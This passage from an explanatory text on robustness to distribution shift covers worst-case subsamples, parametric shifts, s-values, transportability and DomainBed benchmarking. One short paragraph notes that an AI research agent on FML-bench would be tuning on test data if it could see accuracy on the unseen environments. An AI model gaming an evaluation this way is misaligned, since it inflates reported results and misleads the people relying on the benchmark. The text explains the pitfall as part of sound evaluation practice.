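Subbaswamy and colleagues tested the method on models for diagnosing sepsis, using 10,000 held-out patients from the emergency department data described earlier. The data came from Hospital A, where doctors ordered a lactate test for 11% of patients. Doctors at Hospital B, in the same network, ordered it for 23%. The two hospitals had similar patients, so Hospital B provided a real example of the shift under study.

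In Hospital A's data, the worst-case subsample reached a testing rate of 23% at size 0.39. The ordinary model was less accurate at Hospital B than at A, and its accuracy at B was within the 95% confidence interval for the worst-case accuracy at that size.

This is encouraging, but it is only one comparison between two related hospitals. The theory predicts that accuracy at B should be no lower than the worst case, not that the two should match. The method also held disease status fixed, but 2.1% of patients had sepsis at A and 2.8% at B. That difference alone would lower the accuracy of a rule that never reported sepsis by 0.7 percentage points from A to B. Some of the agreement may therefore be luck. The reviewers also needed B's testing rate to know which size to look at.

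The same curves can compare models. Subbaswamy and colleagues used the graph surgery estimator to train a second model that would withstand changes in test ordering. Its advantage over the ordinary model grew as the subsamples shrank, but was statistically significant only at sizes of 0.1 or less. Subsamples that small allow extreme changes, such as a testing rate rising from 11% to 100%.

The ordinary model was also significantly more accurate than qSOFA, a simple clinical score for spotting deteriorating patients, at every subsample size, even though the subsamples were the worst ones for the model and not for qSOFA. However, accuracy is a poor measure for such a rare disease. Because the method keeps disease status fixed, a rule that never reported sepsis would be right about 98% of the time in every subsample. The model's higher accuracy therefore doesn't establish that it is better than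 qSOFA at finding sepsis.

As the worst subsamples got smaller, the correlation between having sepsis and having a test ordered weakened. The model therefore seems likely to do worse in hospitals where doctors test widely instead of selectively, although doubling the testing rate did little harm.

With many mutable variables, it is harder to see what the patients in a bad subsample have in common. *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups* (Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues, 2024) adds a step that describes these patients. The researchers evaluated a model that predicts deterioration on 60,998 hospital stays, with 91 patient and hospital characteristics as mutable variables. The AUC was 0.986 overall and 0.919 in the worst 5%. An algorithm then looked for simple rules that picked out patients in the worst 10%, and found 13 subgroups. The lowest AUC was 0.81, for 562 patients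 with both anaemia and a nonspecific lung disease. Nine of the 13 subgroups were combinations of characteristics, so an analysis of one characteristic at a time would have missed them. Adding training data from patients similar to those with anaemia and lung disease improved the model for that subgroup and overall.

### Ruling out absurd policies

The reviewer still has to choose $q$, and a size that sounds moderate can imply an absurd policy. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) gives an example in which half the patients are ill and doctors test 73% of the ill and 27% of the healthy. A subsample of 20% of the healthy patients can consist entirely of tested ones, and one of 20% of the ill can consist entirely of untested ones. The worst fifth therefore represents a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no ill ones.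 Any size below 0.27 gives the same result.

Thams and colleagues propose describing the change with a few parameters instead. The reviewer names the mechanisms that may change and says how. For test ordering, they use the log-odds of a test, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ for a testing rate $p$:

$$\text{new log-odds} = \text{old log-odds} + \delta_0 + \delta_1 Y.$$

Here $Y$ is 1 for ill patients and 0 for healthy ones, so $\delta_0$ changes testing for everyone and $\delta_1$ changes it further for the ill. The allowed values of the parameters define a parametric robustness set. If the worst policy in the set is unrealistic, the reviewer narrows the set with the help of doctors and searches again. Thams and colleagues illustrate three rounds of this process on a model that is normally 75% accurate.

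| Allowed changes | Worst policy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Any $\delta_0$ and $\delta_1$ | Test all healthy patients and no ill ones | 16% |
| Any $\delta_0$, with $\delta_1$ from −1 to 1 | Test nobody | 50% |
| $\delta_0$ from −1.05 to 1.05, with $\delta_1 = 0$ | Test 30% of patients instead of 50% | 69% |

The accuracy in the second row is 50% because the model assumes that untested patients are healthy, which is true of half of them. The model is the same in all three rounds, so ruling out policies accounts for the entire improvement from 16% to 69%. The 69% would be misleading if a real hospital followed a policy that the experts had ruled out, and Thams and colleagues warn about such false confidence. Still, a doctor can judge whether a testing rate is plausible much more easily than whether $q$ should be 0.2 or 0.4. Similar choices are unresolved in newer methods. For example, *Causal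 Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (2026) penalizes large reweightings but leaves open how strong the penalty should be for a given family of shifts.

The reviewer can estimate the loss under a particular policy by using importance weights. Here, a patient's weight is the probability of their testing decision under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. In the third round, an untested ill patient has a weight of 1.9 and a tested ill patient has a weight of 0.67.

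Importance weighting has two weaknesses. Finding the worst parameters is computationally hard in general, because the loss can have many separate peaks. The estimates also become very noisy when some weights are large. Thams and colleagues work out the variance for estimating the mean of a normal variable after a shift of $\delta$ standard deviations. With $n$ observations, their formulas give a variance of $12.6/n$ at $\delta = 1$ and about $300{,}000/n$ at $\delta = 3$.

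They therefore approximate the loss near the training distribution by a quadratic function. For a single yes/no variable $W$ whose log-odds change by $\delta$, it is

$$E_\delta[\ell] \approx E[\ell] + \delta\,E[\operatorname{cov}(\ell, W \mid Z)] + \frac{\delta^2}{2}\,E\big[\operatorname{cov}\big(\ell, (W - E[W \mid Z])^2 \mid Z\big)\big].$$

The covariances describe how the loss varies with $W$ among patients with the same $Z$, and the reviewer can estimate them from the existing data without weights. In the earlier example with a 20% testing rate, the approximation is $0.10 + 0.04\delta + 0.012\delta^2$. At $\delta = 1$ the testing rate is 40%, and the approximate loss of 0.152 is close to the true 0.151. At $\delta = 4$ the rate is 93% and the approximation gives 0.45, although the loss can't exceed 0.30, so the approximation is suitable only for small shifts. With several parameters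 the approximation is still quadratic, and standard algorithms can quickly find its maximum over all shifts up to a given size.

Thams and colleagues compared the two approaches on a classifier that predicts gender from images of faces. They don't endorse the task, but researchers often use it to study bias. They generated the images from gender and eight other attributes, such as age, baldness and lipstick, with 31 parameters controlling how common the eight attributes were, so they could generate new images under any shift and measure the true accuracy. The table gives averages over 100 validation sets.

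| Shift | True accuracy | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2% | – |
| Worst shift found with the quadratic approximation | 87.4% | 86.3% |
| Worst shift found with importance weights | 88.9% | 82.1% |

The approximation found the more harmful shift in 96 of the 100 sets and took 0.01 seconds on average, compared with 2.14 seconds for importance weighting. Its predictions were also more accurate. When estimates of harm are noisy, searching for the highest one tends to pick a shift whose harm is overestimated. When Thams and colleagues used importance weights only to evaluate the shift the approximation had found, the estimate was just as accurate, also 86.3%. So noisy weights seem to be a bigger problem when searching for a shift than when evaluating one.

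One of the harmful shifts raised the share of older women who were bald from 4.7% to 10.9%, which suggests that the classifier used baldness as a clue. When the search allowed shifts four times as large, the average drop in accuracy rose from 3.8 to 23 percentage points. These results come from simulated faces with a known causal graph, so they are evidence about how well the search works, not which shifts occur in practice. The method also requires data on every attribute that shifts, and it can't describe a change in how images look when the attributes stay the same.

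### Moving data points as well as reweighting them

The distributional perturbation analysis of Blanchet and colleagues, which looks for the smallest change that raises the risk to a threshold $r$, also covers corrupted data. It allows data points to be reweighted, moved to new input values, or both, while their labels stay fixed. The size of a move is $\theta_1$ times the squared distance, and the size of a reweighting is $\theta_2$ times a divergence such as KL. Setting $\theta_1$ to infinity rules out moving points, and setting $\theta_2$ to infinity rules out reweighting them.

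This looks like a search over all possible distributions, but its dual form with KL divergence is a search for one number $t$:

$$\max_{t \ge 0} \; t r - \theta_2 \log E\left[\exp\left(\frac{1}{\theta_2}\max_{x'}\big\{t\,\ell(x', y) - \theta_1\|x' - x\|^2\big\}\right)\right].$$

The inner maximum gives the most damaging way to move each data point, allowing for the cost of moving it. For a neural network, this is the same problem as finding an adversarial example, a slightly changed input that makes the model fail. The solution gives the new position and weight of every point, so the reviewer can inspect the distribution that would harm the model most.

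When the loss simply counts errors, the reweighting part of the analysis can give more weight to exactly the cases that the model got wrong, as in the search over individual losses above. Any classifier with a 10% error rate therefore needs the same KL divergence, 0.15, to reach 30%, whatever its mistakes have in common. If only reweighting is allowed, the result gives no information beyond the original error rate.

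Blanchet and colleagues tested the analysis on small neural networks that predict whether Californians earn more than $50,000. They compared ordinary training with two robust methods, one that trains on adversarially changed inputs and one that gives more weight to cases with a high loss. Both produced more stable models than ordinary training. The first did better when the analysis put a small penalty on moving data points, and the second when it put a small penalty on reweighting them.

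The analysis can also change one input at a time to find the ones a model depends on most. For the income models, the indicator for being American Indian was among the five most sensitive inputs. The neural network was 82% accurate overall but only 72% accurate for the racial group with the lowest accuracy. Adversarial training on the American Indian indicator alone raised this lowest accuracy more than the other methods did. The test seems useful for finding bias, but it doesn't simulate a realistic shift, because it changes only how someone's race appears in the data and a new population would differ in other ways too.

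Monteiro and Loubes use a related approach in *Evaluating Black-Box Vulnerabilities with Wasserstein-Constrained Data Perturbations* (2026). The reviewer specifies a new average for an input, and the method finds the closest distribution with that average. To raise the average age by five years, it adds five years to everyone's age. But nobody knows what these people would earn if they were five years older, so Monteiro and Loubes can't calculate the model's accuracy and report only how its predictions change. Blanchet and colleagues can calculate the risk because they assume that the labels stay the same, which makes sense for a faulty measurement but not for an ageing population.

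*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on what happens when the reviewer makes the wrong assumption. The experiment used labelled old data and unlabelled new data for a model that predicts which customers will leave a music streaming service. In one scenario, customers really became less active. In another, a database fault recorded zero activity for a random half of them. The table gives the average error in estimating the model's F1-score, which combines the share of its alarms that are right with the share of departing customers it finds.

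| What changed | Assume no change | Reweight old customers | Move data points and keep labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Recording of activity | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well for the change it assumed, but in the other two cases it did worse than assuming no change. Both kinds of change lower recorded activity, so the reviewer can't tell from that alone which method to use. Leest and colleagues recommend checking the data pipeline for faults and reproducing any that turn up, together with the change in customers, in the old labelled data.

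Another option is to test the model on generated data that simulates a shift. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) compares such tests with results on real images. When the scanner changed, its counterfactual tests correctly predicted whether performance would rise or fall for every combination of model and shift. But for female patients, none of the stress tests consistently matched the real results.

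### What one dataset cannot test

Reweighting can only change how common cases are, so it provides no evidence about situations that never occur in the data. For example, an emergency department's records can't show how a model would perform in intensive care, because some events happen only in intensive care. *PhysioTRACE* (2026) reweights test records to remove or reverse an association between the outcome and where a record came from. It explicitly requires that every combination with a positive probability after the shift already occur in the data.

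The worst-case search gives no warning when this requirement fails. If Hospital A never tests children, no subsample of its patients contains a tested child. The method then computes a worst-case risk as if no hospital ever tested children, and that risk may be far too low. Parametric shifts have the same problem, since adding any number to the log-odds of an event with probability zero leaves the probability at zero. A reviewer should therefore count the patients in each relevant combination of $W$ and $Z$ before trusting either method.

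Combinations that are present but rare make the estimates imprecise. The variance formula for the worst-case risk contains a factor of $1/q^2$, but only a fraction $q$ of the patients contribute to the main term, so for a bounded loss the variance grows roughly as $1/q$. A better estimator can't avoid this in general. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, estimating the average over the worst fraction $q$ of a distribution takes about $1/q$ times as much data as estimating an ordinary average to the same precision.

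With 10,000 patients, the 95% confidence interval would be about ±1 percentage point for an error rate of 15% in the worst half, but about ±9 points for an error rate of 30% in the worst 1%. Small subsamples can also make a model look safer than it is, because the fitted loss function may smooth over a small group with very high losses, leaving that group out of the selection. If 2.1% of patients have sepsis, the worst 1% contains only about two sepsis patients, far too few to estimate how often the model would miss the disease.

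## Checking whether an estimated effect holds in other populations

A city can't use a trial's p-value to judge whether a treatment that worked elsewhere would work on its own residents. The p-value is the probability of getting an estimate at least as far from zero as the one observed if the true effect in the sampled population were zero. It measures sampling error, and enrolling more people from that population reduces this error without providing any data on the city's residents.

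Suppose a treatment raises a health score by 4 points in young people and by 1 point in old people. In a trial where 70% of participants are young, the average effect is $0.7 \times 4 + 0.3 \times 1 = 3.1$ points. In a population that is 30% young, it is $0.3 \times 4 + 0.7 \times 1 = 1.9$ points. Each figure is correct for its own population, so enrolling more participants from the first population would not bring the trial's estimate closer to 1.9.

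### Reweighting a trial to match a known population

If the analyst knows how old the other population is, the correction is simple. Each young participant counts $0.3/0.7 = 0.43$ times and each old one $0.7/0.3 = 2.33$ times, which turns 3.1 into 1.9. In general, let $T$ be the treatment, $Y$ the outcome and $Z$ the covariates, meaning background characteristics such as age. With $P$ for the trial population and $P^*$ for the target, the transport formula is

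$$P^*(y \mid do(t)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(t), z)\,P^*(z).$$

The trial supplies the first factor and a census or survey can supply the second, so nobody has to repeat the trial in the target population.

The formula assumes that people with the same $Z$ respond to the treatment in the same way in both populations. For the average effect alone, it is enough that each group with the same $Z$ has the same average effect in both. The trial must also include people from every group in the target population. $Z$ only needs to contain enough covariates to account for the differences between the populations that alter the effect. *Generalizing Causal Effects from Randomized Controlled Trials to Target Populations* calls such a collection a separating set, and notes that the usual methods assume all of its covariates are recorded.

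Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, express the assumption as a condition on a causal graph. They complain that researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private", and want the assumptions written down. The analyst adds a selection node for each mechanism that may differ between the populations, much like the extra nodes in the stability check for a known graph. The formula holds if the treatment $T$ does not influence $Z$ and if, after deleting all arrows into $T$, conditioning on $T$ and $Z$ blocks every path from a selection node to $Y$.

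To see why, start from an identity that is always true:

$$P^*(y \mid do(t)) = \sum_z P^*(y \mid do(t), z)\,P^*(z \mid do(t)).$$

Closing the paths makes the first factor the same in both populations, so we can substitute the trial's version. The second factor equals $P^*(z)$ if the treatment doesn't affect $Z$. This assumption would fail if $Z$ were blood pressure measured after the patient took a drug that lowers it. The substitution is still valid if doctors in the two populations normally prescribe the treatment to different people, because the condition doesn't depend on the arrows into $T$.

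When a relevant covariate is missing, reweighting on the others can widen the gap between the effects estimated in two populations. Jin, Guo and Rothenhäusler (2023), in *Diagnosing the role of observable distribution shift in scientific replications*, simulate a programme that encourages students to read before class. The reading helps much more if the student has taken calculus, which nobody recorded. All students at the first university have taken it, but only about half at the second, mostly the older ones. The second university also runs the programme less well. Their equations imply an effect of 3 at the first university and about 0.88 at the second. Because students at the second university are older, an analyst might reweight them to match the ages at the first. This gives more weight to younger students, who are less likely to have taken calculus, and lowers the effect to about 0.41,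 so the gap grows from 2.1 to 2.6.

### The s-value

Reweighting requires a known target. Without one, an analyst can still ask how much the population would have to change before the effect disappeared. Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021), in *The s-value*, define the s-value of a parameter $\theta$ in a population $P_0$ as

$$s(\theta, P_0) = \sup_P \, \exp\{-D_{KL}(P \,\|\, P_0)\} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta(P) = 0.$$

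This method finds the distribution closest to the original, by KL divergence, at which the parameter is zero, and converts the distance to a number between 0 and 1. A value near 1 means a small shift is enough to bring the parameter to zero. A value of 0 means no reweighting of the population can do so.

When the parameter is the mean of a variable $V$, this again reduces to a search for one number:

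$$s = \inf_\lambda E[e^{\lambda V}].$$

If $V$ is normal with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, then $E[e^{\lambda V}] = \exp(\lambda\mu + \lambda^2\sigma^2/2)$. The exponent is lowest at $\lambda = -\mu/\sigma^2$, which gives

$$s = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\mu^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

A mean of half a standard deviation therefore has an s-value of 0.88, whatever the sample size. A mean of 0.05 standard deviations in a sample of 10,000 has a p-value below one in a million, but its s-value is 0.999. More data make the estimate of the s-value more precise but don't move it towards 0.

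Gupta and Rothenhäusler suggest treating values above 0.6 as a warning. For a normal distribution, 0.6 corresponds to a mean about one standard deviation above zero, so roughly a sixth of the individual values are negative. They base this threshold on experience, but say it should depend on how large a shift the analyst expects.

A directional s-value allows only the distribution of a chosen variable $E$ to change, and keeps everything else the same given $E$. For a mean, it is

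$$s_E = \inf_\lambda E\big[e^{\lambda E[V \mid E]}\big].$$

When $E$ is the covariates, $E[V \mid E]$ is the average treatment effect among people with the same covariates. In the young-old example, both groups benefit and no mix of ages can bring the average effect below 1 point, so the directional s-value for age is 0.

Shifts in age therefore can't change the sign of the effect, but they can change its size. The same calculation works for targets other than zero, and the s-value for a drop from 3.1 to 1.9 is 0.71. If the treatment instead harmed old people by 1 point, the trial would find an average benefit of 2.5. That average would fall to zero in a population that was 20% young, which gives an s-value of 0.59. Spini's *A Simple Measure of Robustness for External Validity under Covariate Shifts* proposes a similar measure, the smallest covariate shift that would invalidate a claim such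 as "the average effect is positive".

### Four datasets with the same p-value

Gupta and Rothenhäusler illustrate the s-value with Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets that the statistician Francis Anscombe constructed to have nearly identical regression lines.

| Dataset | Shape | Slope | p-value | s-value | s-value for shifts in $X$ only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Points scattered around a line | 0.5 | 0.00217 | 0.465 | 0 |
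| 2 | A curve that rises, peaks and falls | 0.5 | 0.00217 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 3 | A straight line with one outlier | 0.5 | 0.00217 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Ten points at $X = 8$ and one at $X = 19$ | 0.5 | 0.00217 | 0 | 0 |

Only the curve exceeds the warning level. The slope of the line fitted to it depends on which part of the curve the data cover, and giving more weight to points beyond the peak flattens the line. In dataset 1 the average relationship is roughly straight, so changing the distribution of $X$ alone doesn't reverse the slope. A general shift can reverse it by giving more weight to the high points on the left and the low points on the right.

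The zeros should be treated with more suspicion. In dataset 4, the one point at $X = 19$ is higher than all the others, so every reweighting that includes it gives a slope between 0.33 and 0.66. The sign is perfectly stable by the definition, but the whole slope depends on one observation, and reweighting can't show what a second observation at $X = 19$ would look like.

The 0 for dataset 3 seems to be a mistake. Putting weights of 0.30, 0.44 and 0.26 on the points at $X = 13$, 14 and 12 makes the slope zero, so the s-value must be at least 0.26. This may be because a regression slope, unlike a mean, leads to a non-convex problem, so the search can stop at a distribution that is closer than its neighbours but not the closest overall. Such an error always makes the parameter look more stable than it is. Gupta and Rothenhäusler also give a quick approximation with the same bias. They warn that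 although a large value from it proves instability, a value near zero does not prove stability.

### A job-training programme

In the 2023 version of their paper, Gupta and Rothenhäusler apply the directional s-value to a randomised trial of an American employment programme from the 1970s. The trial had 722 participants, and the programme raised later earnings by an estimated $820 (standard error $492). The table gives the s-value when only one covariate's distribution changes.

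| Covariate | s-value |
|---|---|
| Age | 0.97 |
| Earnings before the programme | 0.96 |
| Education | 0.91 |
| Hispanic | 0.54 |
| Black | 0.52 |
| Married | 0 |
| No degree | 0 |

An s-value of 0.97 corresponds to a KL divergence of 0.03, which is equivalent to moving the mean of a normal variable by a quarter of a standard deviation. A modest change in participants' ages could therefore reduce the average benefit to zero, but no change in the share of married participants could.

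They then compared two parts of the data, 445 participants for whom earlier researchers had additional earnings records and the remaining 277. The estimated effect was $1,637 in the first group and −$848 in the second, a difference of about 2.6 standard errors. The groups also differed in several covariates. To ensure some overlap, Gupta and Rothenhäusler added between 5% and 30% of the first group to the second, then reweighted this mixture to match the rest of the first group on age, education and previous earnings. This brought the estimated effect closer to the one in the rest of the first group, and matching on all seven covariates did little better. The covariates identified using s-values were therefore the ones worth collecting. Identifying them this way is useful when a full survey of the target population would be expensive.

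The s-values are harder to interpret. The shift that gives the s-value of 0.97 puts more weight on whichever ages had the lowest estimated effects. These ages need not be adjacent, and there may be no town with that age distribution. With 722 participants, the estimated effect at each age is also noisy, so some of the apparent instability may be noise.

Gupta and Rothenhäusler acknowledge that considering the worst direction of shift is too pessimistic when populations differ at random. Their examples shift only the covariates, but the effect among people with the same covariates may also change. For these data, they set the threshold for instability at 0.85 rather than 0.6. They mention work by Devaux and Egami, who base their thresholds on how much real survey datasets differ and provide software called *exr*.

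### How much measured covariates explain

Replications provide a direct test of whether covariates account for the differences between populations. Jin, Guo and Rothenhäusler paired original experiments with their replications and reweighted the participants in each replication to match the original's covariates. Covariates explain whatever part of the gap between the two effects this reweighting removes. Where possible, they then matched the mediators, the variables through which the treatment is supposed to work, such as mood. The remaining gap is due to chance, publication bias or something nobody measured.

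| Experiment | Original effect | Replication effect | Result of the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye movements while remembering a video of a car crash | 1.14 fewer correct answers | 0.09 fewer | Matching makes little difference, and a large gap remains |
| Watching a comedy clip before valuing delayed payments | Value rises by about $3 | Value falls by $0.06 | Matching doesn't shrink the gap, but chance and publication bias could explain all of it |
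| Rating a headline's accuracy before deciding which COVID headlines to share | 0.034 | 0.015 | Covariates explain almost none of the gap, but chance could explain all of it |

(The effect in the last row is the change in how much more willing people are to share true headlines than false ones.)

The eye-movement case is the most informative. The original study had 82 Dutch students, and the replication had 120 Californian students. The replicators suspected that depression explained the difference in results. More than 13% of their students had moderate or severe depression scores, compared with none in the original. But matching on depression, age, sex and the students' initial reactions to the video barely changed the result. Culture is not a convincing explanation either, because another replication in the Netherlands also found little or no effect.

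In the headline experiments, covariates contributed little overall, but they may contribute more for true and false headlines separately. Matching cut the gap roughly in half for each type, though neither change was statistically significant, and the two changes cancelled in the combined effect.

Three pairs are too few to generalise from. In *Beyond reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2025) analysed 680 studies from two projects in which many laboratories ran the same social science experiments. The studies covered 25 hypotheses at 65 sites, and the covariates included age, gender, education, income and political ideology. For each pair of sites, they used the full data from one and only the covariates from the other to compute a 95% prediction interval for the second site's estimate. They checked how often the interval contained the actual estimate.

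Intervals that assumed no difference between the sites contained the target less than 95% of the time. Intervals based on reweighting also fell short, and sometimes did worse than no adjustment, because they understated the remaining uncertainty. Reweighting often failed to bring the estimate closer to the target. These laboratories were following a common protocol, so unexplained differences might be larger between less coordinated studies. Jin and colleagues also cite an analysis of welfare-to-work experiments in which changes in covariates explained less than 10% of the differences between sites.

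### Predicting the part that covariates don't explain

Jin and colleagues found that covariates can still indicate how large the unexplained difference is likely to be. They give each participant a score whose average is the treatment effect. In a trial with equal groups, the score is twice the outcome for treated participants and minus twice the outcome for the others. They split the score into the part that covariates predict and the remainder, and divide each site's shift in the remainder by the remainder's standard deviation. For the covariates they use

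$$t_X = \sqrt{\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left(\frac{\text{difference in the mean of covariate } \ell}{\text{standard deviation of covariate } \ell}\right)^2},$$

where $L$ is the number of covariates. Measured this way, the shift in the remainder was usually smaller than the shift in the covariates.

Covariates can still explain little of the gap, because the two parts of the score have different spreads. Suppose the predictable part has a standard deviation of 1 and the remainder has a standard deviation of 10, and each shifts by 0.1 standard deviations in the same direction. The effect then changes by 0.1 because of covariates and by 1 because of the remainder, so covariates explain only 9% of the gap.

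Jin and colleagues propose a model that may explain the pattern. In it, many small groups of people become more or less common at random from one site to the next. These changes don't favour any characteristic, so measured and unmeasured characteristics shift by similar amounts relative to their standard deviations. The split between treatment and control stays fixed, which makes the shift in the remainder even smaller.

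The practical result is an interval of

$$\text{reweighted estimate} \pm t_X \times \text{standard deviation of the remainder}.$$

It reached 95% coverage for most hypotheses. Worst-case intervals based on a KL ball did too, but they were much wider, even though Jin and colleagues had set the ball's size using the actual differences between sites. This suggests that shifts between such sites rarely take the most damaging direction, so an s-value near 1 may poorly predict what another laboratory would find.

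In the young-old example, the share of young people falls from 70% to 30%, so $t_X$ is 0.87. If the remainder has a standard deviation of 2, the interval runs from about 0.2 to 3.6. It is wide because such a large random change in age would suggest that unrecorded characteristics had changed a lot too. If the researchers had recruited young people on purpose, there would be less reason to expect those other changes, and the interval would probably be too wide. Jin and colleagues found that the intervals had valid coverage but were much wider than necessary in data from 13 groups of participants that other researchers had chosen to be different.

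Recruiting by quota can cause the opposite problem. If two studies match their participants on every recorded covariate, $t_X$ and the width of the interval are both close to zero, however much the unrecorded characteristics differ. Jin and colleagues say that the analyst then can't gauge the hidden shift without additional information, and may have to assume a limit on it and compute the worst case.

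## Comparing a model's performance across real datasets

When labelled data from several environments exist, a reviewer can measure a model's performance in each of them instead of estimating it by reweighting. This tests everything that differs between the environments, including changes nobody thought to model. But the result depends on which environments the reviewer picks, and on whether the developer has already used them. A sound test has five steps:

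1. Choose environments that differ in the way the claim describes.
2. Hold out whole environments instead of random rows from all of them.
3. Make every choice about the model without looking at the held-out environments.
4. Report the performance in each environment as well as the shift gap.
5. Treat the environment as the unit when stating uncertainty.

*Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) draws a useful distinction between diversity shift and correlation shift. Under diversity shift, the new inputs come from a region that the training data didn't cover, such as images from a new make of scanner. Under correlation shift, a misleading association weakens or reverses. For instance, old scanners may no longer be associated with severe illness once the sickest patients are no longer on the wards that use them. A model can withstand one kind of shift and fail under the other, so testing it at ten hospitals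 with ten new scanners may still reveal little about how it handles correlation shift.

The second step matters because a random split puts data from every hospital in both halves. A model can then score higher by recognising the hospital, as the pooled pneumonia network did.

The shift gap should appear alongside the absolute figures because a model can perform poorly everywhere and still have no gap. The mortality model that I-SPEC protected against all 12 possible changes did slightly better at the new hospitals than where it was trained, but the unprotected model outperformed it at all three hospitals.

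### Tuning without the test environment

The third step is easy to get wrong without noticing. Developers choose hyperparameters, the settings that training doesn't learn, by comparing candidate models on validation data, and many researchers did not report which data they had used. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a test bed with seven image collections, to compare methods fairly. Each collection has several environments, which in PACS are photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches.

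Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz hid one environment at a time, trained on the others, and tried 20 random settings for each algorithm. They repeated the study twice more, training 45,900 neural networks in total. When they chose settings using held-back data from the training environments, ordinary training on the pooled data had an average accuracy of 67.0%. Eight methods designed to do better in new environments scored between 65.5% and 67.2%. They later extended the comparison to fourteen algorithms, and again none beat ordinary training by more than one point.

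Ordinary training also beat the best published averages on the four collections where the researchers made that comparison. They suspect this was due to a larger network, altered copies of the training images and careful tuning, and note that rival methods might also benefit from these changes.

Results on Colored MNIST, the coloured-digit dataset introduced with invariant risk minimization (IRM), show how much tuning matters. The table gives average accuracy in the hidden environment.

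| Data used to choose the settings | Ordinary training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Held-back data from the training environments | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Each training environment in turn, left out of training | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Data from the hidden environment | 58.5% | 70.2% |

A researcher who tuned IRM on the hidden environment and ordinary training on the others would report an 18-point gain for IRM. When both are tuned the same way, without the hidden environment, IRM is 0.2 points worse. IRM can evidently produce a better model, but neither of the two tuning methods that exclude the hidden environment selected the settings that produce it.

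Tuning on held-back data from the training environments assumes that the new environment resembles them. Tuning by leaving out one training environment at a time assumes that old and new environments come from a common population. The second assumption seems closer to what a developer wants, but tuning this way lowered the average accuracy of ordinary training from 67.0% to 63.8%. About four fifths of that loss came from Colored MNIST, which has only three environments. With one hidden for testing and another left out for tuning, each candidate model has only one environment to learn from.

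Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommend that anyone who proposes a method also specify how to choose its settings, and that researchers label any result tuned on the test environment as such. *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* (2026) follows good practice by giving every method the same number of settings to try and selecting among them only by accuracy on the training environments.

### Counting environments instead of patients

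The standard errors in such studies often understate the uncertainty about how a model would perform on kinds of data the study didn't include. DomainBed reports an average accuracy of 85.7% for ordinary training on PACS, with a standard error of 0.5, which measures how much the average varies across repeats of the study on the same four styles. Accuracy was 88.1% on paintings, 78.0% on cartoons, 97.8% on photographs and 79.1% on sketches. If these four were a random sample of styles, the 95% confidence interval for the average over all styles would run from about 71% to 100%.

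The styles are not a random sample, and the four networks share training data, so this interval is only a rough guide. Comparing two methods style by style removes some of the variation. Ordinary training beat the previous best published result on PACS by an average of 1.3 points. The difference was 5.1 points on paintings and −1.4, 1.0 and 0.5 on the other styles. The same rough calculation gives an interval of about −3 to 6 points for the average gain.

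Extra training runs don't make up for having few environments. *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (2026) reports 540 runs, but they cover only 12 held-out environments. Its confidence intervals come from resampling the runs, so they don't measure how much the results would change with other environments. Adding patients from the same hospitals has the same limitation. With only a handful of environments, listing every result, including the worst, is more informative than giving an average with a narrow interval.

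### Where these benchmarks stand now

Newer methods sometimes beat ordinary training on DomainBed's collections, but the gains are modest. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports 83.8% on PACS for ordinary training, 81.1% for IRM and 86.4% for a newer method, SAGM. The gains can depend on the setup. When Behnam and Wang kept the pretrained part of the network fixed, their causal method had the best average accuracy on three collections, with gains of 2.1 to 4.2 points. When they trained the whole network and held out the PACS photographs, their method scored 95.0%, compared with 95.1% for ordinary training and 95.2% for IRM.

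These scores are harder to interpret because most networks now start from weights that someone else pretrained on a huge collection of images. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) listed these weights as a gap in DomainBed's rules. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025) say it is unclear whether the special training methods are improving or only the pretrained networks are. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* warns that web-scale collections cover so many styles that they may include the style that is supposed to be unseen. It introduces datasets that keep natural images and artistic renditions strictly apart. A hospital judging an X-ray model should also ask whether its test images come from a public collection that the pretraining may have included.

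Other benchmarks use more realistic shifts. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) reports that WILDS, a benchmark of ten real-world datasets, showed that large gaps remain even for methods that do well on synthetic tasks. It adds that NICO++, another benchmark, showed that earlier datasets covered only a narrow range of shifts.

DomainBed has also become a task for AI research agents. In *FML-bench* (2026), an agent starts from ordinary training on Colored MNIST and tries to raise accuracy on unseen environments. It can see the results of its earlier attempts. If those results include accuracy on the unseen environments, the agent is tuning on the test data, which it can do much faster than a person.

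### Splitting a drop into its causes

After finding a drop in performance, a reviewer needs to explain it. Suppose that at the old hospital, a model is wrong about 10% of patients in one group and 30% in another. The groups make up 80% and 20% of patients, so the overall error rate is 14%. At a new site, each group makes up half the patients and the error rates are 10% and 40%, so the overall error rate is 25%.

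To split the rise of 0.11, first change the mix of patients and keep the old error rates. This gives $0.5 \times 0.10 + 0.5 \times 0.30 = 0.20$. The mix therefore explains 0.06 of the rise, and the changed relationship between inputs and outcome explains the other 0.05. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) gives the general formula. Write $\ell_0(X)$ and $\ell_1(X)$ for the expected loss among patients with inputs $X$ at the old and new sites, and $E_0$ and $E_1$ for averages over their patients:

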